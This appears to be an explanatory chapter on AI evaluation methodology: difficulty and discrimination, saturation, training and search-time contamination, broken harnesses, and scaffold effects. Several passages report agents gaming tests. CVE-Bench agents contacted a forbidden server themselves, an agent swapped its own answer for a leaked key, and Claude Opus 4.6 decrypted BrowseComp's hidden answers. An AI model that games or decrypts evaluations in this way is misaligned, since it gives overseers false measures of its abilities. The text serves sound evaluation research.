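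In test theory, the study of how examinations measure people, p is called the item difficulty, although a high value means an easy problem. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes how Terminal-Bench 2.0 also defines difficulty by pass rate. A task is easy if leading models using a standard scaffold pass it at least two thirds of the time on average, and hard if they pass it less than one third of the time. Because these labels depend on the leading models, they go out of date as models improve.

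Evaluators need to know a problem's discrimination as well as its difficulty. Discrimination is how much more often strong models pass the problem than weak ones. If a request has two equally plausible meanings and every model picks one at random, about half will pass and the variance will be at its maximum, but the grades won't measure skill. A simple measure of discrimination is the pass rate of the stronger half of models minus that of the weaker half. If 80% of the stronger models pass and 30% of the weaker ones do, the discrimination is 50 percentage points. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, note that researchers also remove unsuitable problems using item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together.

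A task has negative discrimination when stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones, which suggests that the task is faulty. METR's tasks that penalised models for following the instructions could produce this pattern. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) looked for faults in τ-bench's airline tasks by checking those with negative discrimination and those that agents passed less than 5% of the time. With only a few models, negative discrimination can easily arise by chance, so it is a reason to read the transcripts before deciding whether to delete the task.

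Unexpected successes should be checked too. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, which was meant to make the website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Preventing this lowered their success rate by 10%.

### Saturation

An evaluation is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic counts an evaluation as saturated once an agent passes every problem that can be solved, so the ceiling can be well below 100%. In early 2026, the best model on SWE-bench Verified was within three percentage points of the ceiling if the problems that OpenAI found faulty were all impossible.

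When a model already scores near the maximum on an evaluation, a large improvement in ability can look small. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model a single attempt at each coding problem and did not capture gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new evaluation for agents, which showed the progress more clearly.

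Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them high or very high. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The count of 29 depends heavily on their decision to replace the number of questions with its square root, which they did to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93% on a benchmark of 2,500 questions. If the index uses the full 2,500, the gap is about three times its standard error, and saturation is very low. If it uses the square root, 50, the gap is less than half its standard error, and saturation is high. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when the researchers switched between the two methods, although their order changed little.

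The index can also be high when all the leading models score equally badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a benchmark can recover from it when a new kind of model arrives. Saturation can be good news, because models that reach the ceiling of a valid benchmark have learned to do the task.

### How hard the problems should be

In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for tests built from tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, partly because models were saturating existing tests so quickly. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out, leading models scored under 2%, but OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 56% to 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for experts with PhDs.

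The other reason is that if a model passes an easy test of some dangerous skill, it may still be far from able to cause serious harm, although a model that fails probably lacks the skill. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could do the dangerous thing itself.

The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, and then get stuck in an interactive program that people find easy. Making a task longer or its output format more complicated also causes failures, but these are weak evidence about problem-solving ability. Bercovich wants the difficulty to come from working out an approach, and recommends running several strong models to check whether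 it does.

Evaluators also shouldn't make a test hard just by keeping the problems that a model failed. Suppose a model passes 70% of a pool and the evaluator keeps the other 30%. That model scores 0% on the new test, but if its failures were pure luck, another model of the same ability would score 70%, which would look like enormous progress. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so the jump would be smaller in practice, but shash42 warns that even some luck would make scores rise faster than ability. Filtering also increases the share of impossible problems. If they were 5% of the original pool, they make up a sixth of the new test.

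Making wrong options harder to reject carries a similar risk. MMLU-Pro's extra options lowered scores, but Balepur and colleagues found that some were implausible and that some questions now had more than one right answer.

Models may score zero on very hard problems for years. Until that changes, the problems cannot be used to rank models, and the scores don't show whether a problem is hard or broken. A reference solution or an expert who solves the problem can show which it is. Partial credit lets the evaluator see progress before any agent finishes a task. For example, an agent could get one mark for finding an incorrect total and another for correcting it. Open Philanthropy prefers such graded scores to pass or fail.

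Easy problems have uses other than ranking models, which is all the variance formula covers. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before and should have a pass rate near 100%. If a new version fails a problem that every version has passed for a year, the developer learns a lot from that failure.

Easy problems can also help show that a dangerous ability is absent. If a model cannot complete a simple step that every version of an attack requires, it cannot carry out the attack alone. This inference holds only if the step is necessary, people have shown that the problem can be solved, and the model had suitable tools and enough attempts.

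## Contamination by problems or answers the model has already seen

A model may pass a clear and difficult problem only because it has seen the answer before. Contamination, or exposure to the problems or their answers, can happen in training, because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions appear. It can also happen during the test if an agent can search the web. NIST points out that an agent may find a solution online even when the problem is too new to have been in the model's training data.

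In the workbook evaluation, exposure could take several forms:

- The problem: the training data included the faulty workbook but not the correction.
- The answer: the training data included the corrected workbook too.
- A close variant: the training data included the same workbook and its correction, with different figures.
- Discussion of the source: the training data included a forum thread in which the workbook's owner complains that the March total leaves out the last row.
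- An answer found during the test: the agent searches for the file name and downloads the corrected workbook.

A model can sometimes solve a problem because it has seen discussion of the problem's source. In one SWE-bench Verified problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the problem, recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes contain that information. OpenAI had begun to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

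### Memorising answers and learning skills

To measure the effect of contamination, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to about zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

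A stronger model might have learned more. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models have, and it solved almost none of the problems without contamination. A model that can already do some algebra could learn a method from the same solutions and apply it to new problems.

Researchers disagree about where practice ends and contamination begins. Schaeffer and colleagues define contamination as including the benchmark itself in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, also include "data closely resembling benchmark questions". Under this wider definition, training a model on thousands of new word problems in the style of GSM8K may count as contamination. Yet GSM8K and MATH both come with separate training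 problems for this kind of practice.

Whether such practice matters depends on what the evaluator claims. If a model has practised on many workbooks with a missing row, its score fairly measures how well it finds missing rows but is a poor guide to how it handles other errors. If the model has memorised these fifty workbooks, the score does not even show that it can find missing rows.

### Correcting a score

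Suppose that a model has seen a share c of the problems and passes those at rate q, and that it passes the unseen problems at rate p. Its observed score s is:

s = (1 − c)p + cq

Rearranging gives the pass rate on unseen problems:

p = (s − cq)/(1 − c)

Suppose Model A passed 60% of all the workbooks, had already seen 20% of them, and passed 95% of those it had seen. Its pass rate on the unseen workbooks is then (0.60 − 0.20 × 0.95)/0.80, or about 51%, so contamination added almost 9 percentage points to its score.

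Contamination raises the score by s − p, which equals c(q − p). Even a model that has seen every problem can gain at most 3 points if it would have passed 97% of them anyway, but it can gain up to 80 if it would have passed 20%. The formula assumes that the seen and unseen problems are equally hard. If the seen ones are easier, the model would have passed more of them without exposure, so the formula overestimates the effect.

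### Looking for traces of training

Evaluators seldom know which problems a model has seen. Developers can search their own models' training data for strings of consecutive words from each problem, but outsiders usually cannot, because many developers do not disclose that data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also describes this difficulty.

Outsiders can search the web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and then Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found contamination levels between 1% and 47% in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The search fees cost about $900. This method cannot detect exposure through private data.

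*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies a simpler search to 513 questions from MMLU. The search flags a question if the results contain more than 30% of its eight-word strings and the exact text of the right answer. It flagged 13.8% of them. The paper estimates that removing such questions would lower scores in science, technology and mathematics by about 5.4 percentage points. That estimate is uncertain, because a page can be online without being in a model's training data, and the search would miss a reworded copy of a question.

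A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In a likelihood test, the evaluator checks whether the model gives the exact wording of a problem an unusually high probability, which suggests that the model trained on it. Ordinary phrases also get high probabilities, so the evaluator needs a baseline for comparison. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

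Dhar and colleagues mention a test that compares the published order of a benchmark's questions with shuffled orders. If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 random shuffles, it was probably trained on the file, because an unexposed model would produce this result only about once in a hundred tests. The test can miss exposure if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the training data contained them on separate pages.

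### OpenAI's memory probe

An evaluator can also ask a model to reproduce a problem or its solution, which requires no access to training data or probabilities. OpenAI automated this in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the ID, description, reference fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns, and after each reply it could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer.

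After each turn, a judge model rated the leakage from "none" to "strong", based on how much new detail about the problem had appeared. Because GPT-5 had the reference fix, another judge checked every strong case to see whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a description about avoiding a database query "when username is None". It named the right function and wrote the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password, although the hint did not mention passwords.
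- Claude Opus 4.5 received a hint about a change to astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted the code that the fix had removed, along with the comment above it.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification code. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

The Gemini example is stronger evidence of contamination than the Claude example, because Gemini could hardly have guessed the line numbers. The code that Claude quoted was in astropy before the fix, and an agent attempting the problem can read it. The quotation shows that Claude had seen the project, but it is weaker evidence that Claude knew anything that would help it pass.

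OpenAI also doesn't say how many problems each model recalled, so the probe shows that contamination happened but not how much it raised the scores. Even if the probe had found nothing, a model could still have been contaminated, since it may fail to recite a fix on request but still use it while solving the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

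### Testing on new problems

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. This requires dated problems and a reliable cutoff. A lower score on the newer problems suggests contamination, but they may also be harder. The dates can also be misleading, because a question posted last month may be a copy of a much older one, and a developer may add recent text in a later stage of training.

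A matched test reduces differences in difficulty by making the new problems as similar as possible to the old ones. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built one for GSM8K, called GSM1k. People wrote the problems without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K examples and a target number of solution steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

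Several checks suggested that the new problems were as hard as those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two older models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

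The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. A small gap could be chance, since a score of 70% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K, but this explained only part of the variation (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

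Even the models that had probably memorised some answers could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues think that the leading models' scores dropped little or not at all because these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. More careful filtering of the training data seems a less likely explanation, because Mistral Large had no drop while the smaller Mistral models did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

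*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found much larger gaps for web-searching agents. It is a counterpart to BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, but its facts are at most 90 days old. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. People took about as long on both tests and solved a similar number of questions, so the new questions do not seem harder in general.

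These gaps may be so much larger than GSM1k's because a strong model can work out a sum it has never seen, but must either remember or find an obscure fact. They do not measure contamination alone, because a model may remember a fact from an ordinary web page without ever having seen BrowseComp. Its answer then shows real knowledge but is little evidence of its ability to search, which BrowseComp is meant to measure.

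### Answers found during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examines the pages that three agents from the search company Perplexity retrieved while answering Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent calculated an answer itself, then replaced it with a different one from the copy.

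These questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the full score is only about half a point. Other sites may have leaked answers too. The full score also fell when they limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release, but that limit may have excluded legitimate information as well as leaks.

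In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of exposure: search results that point to benchmark pages, pages that contain the question or its source but not the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. On one, MedMCQA, it found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions, got about 95% of those right, and scored 87.3% overall. The formula above then gives a pass rate of about 85% on the other questions, so the leaked answers added between two and three points. Without web search the agent scored 72.5%, so most of the gain from searching probably came from legitimate information.

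Wang and colleagues also report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark page appeared in the search results (20.8%). But those questions may have been harder for other reasons. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its score.

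Frequent leaks do not always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it had little room to improve.

It can also be hard to say whether a page is a leak. Valyu, an agent that appears to rely on sources such as the medical library PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues counted leaks for 78%. Finding the original article spoils a benchmark meant to test reasoning, but it may be the right thing to do if the benchmark is meant to test research.

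Agents can also look for the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how Claude recognized that it was working on the BrowseComp benchmark, whose makers had encrypted the answers. Claude found the decryption key in public code, downloaded another copy of the encrypted file from Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent BrowseComp run. It blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, and eight of the answers were still right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%. Rerunning the problems is fairer than marking them wrong, because a model that used a leak might have solved the problem without it.

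Evaluators can look for such leaks by comparing everything an agent retrieved with the reference solution. *Agent2World* (2025) reports finding no shared strings of ten words or symbols in 50 problems from two benchmarks. This kind of search would catch direct copying, but it might miss a page that explained the solution in different words.

### Whether exposure matters much

Much of this evidence supports the objection that exposure often barely changes a score. The 2023 web-search study found that contamination had little effect on MMLU scores, although it clearly raised scores on ARC and HellaSwag. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The same copies would be a tiny fraction of a leading model's much larger training text, and the researchers found that adding fresh text weakened the effect of contamination.

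Long answers are also harder to recite than short ones. Evaluators can set how randomly a model chooses its words, and one wrong word can stop it from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised this randomness from none to a common setting, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, while those of lightly contaminated models only halved. Recalling a multiple-choice answer takes just a few words, so results about contamination from multiple-choice tests may not apply to tests with long answers, or vice versa.

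Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost their advantage sooner when the researchers added fresh text. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger in leading models, which are much larger than those tested.

A small average effect can still change a ranking. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2% apart on Humanity's Last Exam. The 31 almost impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, but a model that has memorized the original fixes can outscore a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized them.

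Exposure therefore matters most on problems that a model would otherwise fail, and in comparisons between models with different exposure.

### Protecting the problems

Most protections against contamination also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluation.

| Protection | How it can fail | Cost to outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | They may leak when the evaluator sends them to a developer's model | Outsiders cannot look for faulty problems |
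| Paired public and private sets | The two sets may differ in difficulty | Outsiders can inspect only the public set |
| A marker string in every file | Developers may ignore it, and copies may omit it | None |
| Password-protected files | Someone may publish the password or an open copy | Small, if anyone can get the password |
| New problems at intervals | Later models may train on them | Outsiders have less time to find faults, and scores from different versions are hard to compare |
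| Blind testing by a third party | The third party may leak the problems or miss faults in them | Outsiders see the scores but not the problems |

A marker string is a unique piece of text that lets developers find benchmark files and remove them from their training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by these strings, password-protecting published files and writing more benchmarks privately. Serious faults in private problems can go unnoticed, though. Outside programmers could examine the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified only because the benchmark was public.

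One compromise is to keep the problems private for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95% on it. They also held back some finished problems in case the others leaked when sent to commercial models. An evaluator with a paired set can publish half the problems for inspection and keep the other half private to check for contamination. If the evaluator divided the problems at random, a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen some of it.

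Some benchmarks add or update problems regularly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. *GISA* (2026) describes a test of search agents with one set of stable questions and another whose answers are updated periodically. The evaluator has to keep doing this work, and each new batch of questions or answers can introduce faults.

NIST's blind testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026. An outside organisation supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers submit their models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, the first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in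 videos, and performance on so few tasks may not carry over to others.

In a programme like this, the developer has to trust the tester with its model. More often, the evaluator sends the problems to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to use them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google trial that avoids both requirements. The trial puts the model and the problems in a secure area of a cloud computer, where cryptographic checks let each side verify that its own material stays private.

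OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (its parameters), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Google DeepMind therefore could not tell whether a low score came from the model or from a badly written problem.

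## Tools and test software that work

A model can fail a clear, solvable and unfamiliar problem because the software around it broke. The tools and test software must therefore work well enough that any failure is caused by the model, not by the harness, scaffold or environment. If the spreadsheet tool crashes while Model A is saving a correct workbook, the harness may record the same zero as it would for a wrong correction.

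Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and had a language model search 1,634 of the transcripts for problems. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one barrier, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a code library that would not load. The agent might have failed even without the barrier.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired or discarded 247 of the 731 tasks mainly because of the grading software or the environment, which was the most common reason. Many of these repairs only reduced the number of tests that the harness ran, so some of the 247 tasks may never have produced wrong grades.

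### Faults that look like a model's failure

An error message is a fair part of the test if an agent asks for a sheet that does not exist, but the tool is broken if it returns the same message for a sheet that does. You can't tell these cases apart by counting error messages. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded.

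The connection to the model can also fail. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses GPQA Diamond to compare companies that offer the same open model. Some refused requests that came too quickly, returned empty or incomplete answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which lowered some companies' scores substantially. It did this to show the size of the problem, and normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

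**Resource limits that are too low can make tasks fail.** Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's container (the isolated space where the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks.

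For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
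| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Tripling the memory limit prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would not have reached a right answer anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory now let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large software packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

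A memory limit can therefore change what a test measures, even if nothing is broken. Anthropic recommends that evaluators guarantee each task a certain amount of memory, set a higher cut-off, and choose the two so that scores at either level differ by no more than would be expected by chance. The right gap depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

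Evaluators can check whether a limit is too low by raising it and repeating the test. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, it worried that 8 million tokens (short pieces of text) might be too few. It repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the result barely changed.

Leftover files or data can let a model pass without doing the task. If Model A corrects a workbook and the harness does not restore the faulty version, Model B starts with a correct file and can pass by doing nothing. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, the reference answers stayed in the processor's memory, and Zhu and colleagues note that an agent's code could read them there.

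Files that an agent leaves behind or edits can also cause grading errors. Python keeps compiled copies of the code it runs, and Dan and colleagues found that the grading software sometimes loaded an old copy instead of the agent's fix. In 44 runs, an agent's edits to certain test files stopped the harness from installing the hidden tests. The repaired benchmark copies the agent's changes into a fresh container and grades them there.

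**Websites that change.** OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and many of its graders looked for particular elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered the leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, this implies that the agent would otherwise have passed all 13. A weaker agent would have lost less, so the broken tasks also narrowed the gap between the scores of strong and weak agents. The 13 tasks are only 3.5% of the 369 in the full benchmark.

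XLANG, the group that created OSWorld, later addressed more than 300 issues, including website changes, and released OSWorld-Verified. Eight tasks that use Google Drive can still fail during setup because of network changes, so XLANG's *OSWorld* page lets evaluators omit them and report a score on the other 361. If one evaluator omits these tasks and another counts them as failures, the same agent's scores can differ by up to 2 points.

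Zhu and colleagues advise against live sites for this reason. Saved copies of websites would prevent such changes, but they remove some of the difficulties of the real web. An evaluator who needs live sites can at least check before each run that every task still works.

**Parsing can lose correct answers.** The harness has to find the final answer in the model's reply. Zhu and colleagues mention a parser for the MATH benchmark that requires the answer to start with "Answer:". A model that has not been told to use this format may solve the problem and still be marked wrong.

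Results can also go missing after grading. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) checked 41 runs on SWE-bench Verified with developer-reported scores and found two with broken result files. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Recalculating the score from the individual results exposes this kind of fault.

**Content filters.** A filter might block a payroll workbook because it contains bank details, so the model never receives the problem. This is a limitation of the product if the evaluation is for a buyer who wants help with payroll, but missing data if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model itself can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on and why. It also suggests searching transcripts for typical refusal phrases, because a model may decline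 a problem without the harness reporting an error.

### How to check the software

Evaluators can find most of these faults before they pay for a full run:

1. **Run the reference solution through the full harness.** A script should take the agent's place and submit the known solution in the same container, with the same tools and limits. Every problem should pass. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for contributors to a shared library of tests, recommends keeping such a script with the evaluation. Dan and colleagues report that on all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark, the reference solution passes and an empty one fails.
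2. **Run each tool alone.** From inside the agent's environment, give the tool an input with a known result. Then give it a bad input and see whether the error message would help an agent recover. Record the version of the tool, since an update may change its behaviour.
3. **Reset and repeat.** Edit some files, interrupt a command halfway, reset the environment and run the reference solution again. A reference solution is tidier than a real agent, so a single clean run will not reveal faults like the old compiled code.
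4. **Try a few problems with a strong model.** Inspect Evals suggests using this to see how many steps, tokens and seconds a problem takes before fixing the limits. The international network also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because a large gap may mean that a company is serving a degraded version of the model.
5. **Read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause.** This should include some problems that the model passed, because leftover files and leaked answers can raise a score.

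The fifth step can catch faults that the others miss. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for τ-bench runs with a scaffold from the benchmark's official code when they found that the scaffold's worked examples included actual test problems. A reference solution would not have revealed this. They dropped the scaffold's results from their analysis.

The harness also has to record errors for anyone to find them. Inspect Evals advises programmers to let most errors stop the run, because a program that catches an error and continues may record a broken connection as a wrong answer.

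METR's guidance on drawing out a model's abilities sorts failures into three types. A failure is "spurious" if it has nothing to do with underlying ability and has a simple fix that would work on any set of tasks. Examples include a scaffold that cuts off the end of the instructions and an incorrectly set time limit. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A failure is a "tradeoff" if the fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For instance, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

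METR recommends that evaluators correct every spurious failure by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure, or counting the run as a success. Counting it as a success makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, but in a comparison between models it would favour whichever model had the most crashes. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not used them in a full evaluation when it wrote the guidance.

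Suppose time-outs caused 5 of Model A's 20 failures in the workbook evaluation. Until the evaluator reruns those problems, A's score could be from 30 out of 50 (60%) to 35 out of 50 (70%). Dropping the five would give 30 out of 45, or 67%, but this assumes that A would have done as well on them as on the others. Large workbooks are more likely to time out and may also be harder. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, so A's true score may be nearer 60%.

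The evaluator should rerun every problem where the log shows the fault, for all the models. Rerunning A's ordinary failures too would give A second chances that the other models did not get. If the time limit is part of the skill being tested, perhaps because customers will not wait more than ten minutes, the time-outs are real failures and the score stays at 60%.

### How much the scaffold matters

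A scaffold without any faults can still suit one model better than another. CORE-Bench's makers had tested every model in a scaffold of their own, CORE-Agent. They then tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page give these scores, from before the corrections to the grading:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
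|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first with one scaffold and last with the other. Of the 53 points that Opus 4.5 gained on this benchmark, 36 came from changing the scaffold and 17 from correcting the test. The benchmark's makers were unsure why the scaffold made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

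Other evidence suggests that such large effects are not universal. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It measures time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the role of chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that people mostly use both products while checking in on the work, whereas in its tests the agent works alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

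Bulut estimated how much of the difference in ability between runs came from the model and how much from the scaffold. This is hard to do with a public leaderboard, because most models appear there with only one scaffold. In 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The scaffold's share is uncertain (interval 2% to 39%). Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar, at 88%, 8% and 4%.

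These shares describe a whole group of models, some much stronger than others. When two models are nearly equal in ability, the scaffold can still determine which one scores higher. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. The table above shows a reversal on CORE-Bench too, despite its high estimate.

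Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold change moved GPT-4o's score by up to 4 of 15 τ-bench tasks, but another model's score moved by 2 tasks when it was rerun with no changes.

### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in the same scaffold. Supporters argue that this compares models under equal conditions. If the evaluator adjusts the scaffold for each model, the score partly reflects the effort put into adjusting it, and Epoch AI warns that the adjustments may overfit to the test. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold usually enough to compare models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

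Using the same scaffold for every model can still be unfair. An evaluator who develops the scaffold while testing Model A will naturally fix the problems Model A runs into. CORE-Bench's developers had assumed that models and scaffolds were independent enough for one scaffold to work for all models. After the Claude Code result, they began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

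For questions about risk, METR recommends testing with the best scaffold and tools available. People who misuse a model will not limit themselves to the evaluator's scaffold, and they can keep improving their own after the test ends, so a low score with a poor scaffold is weak evidence that the model is safe.

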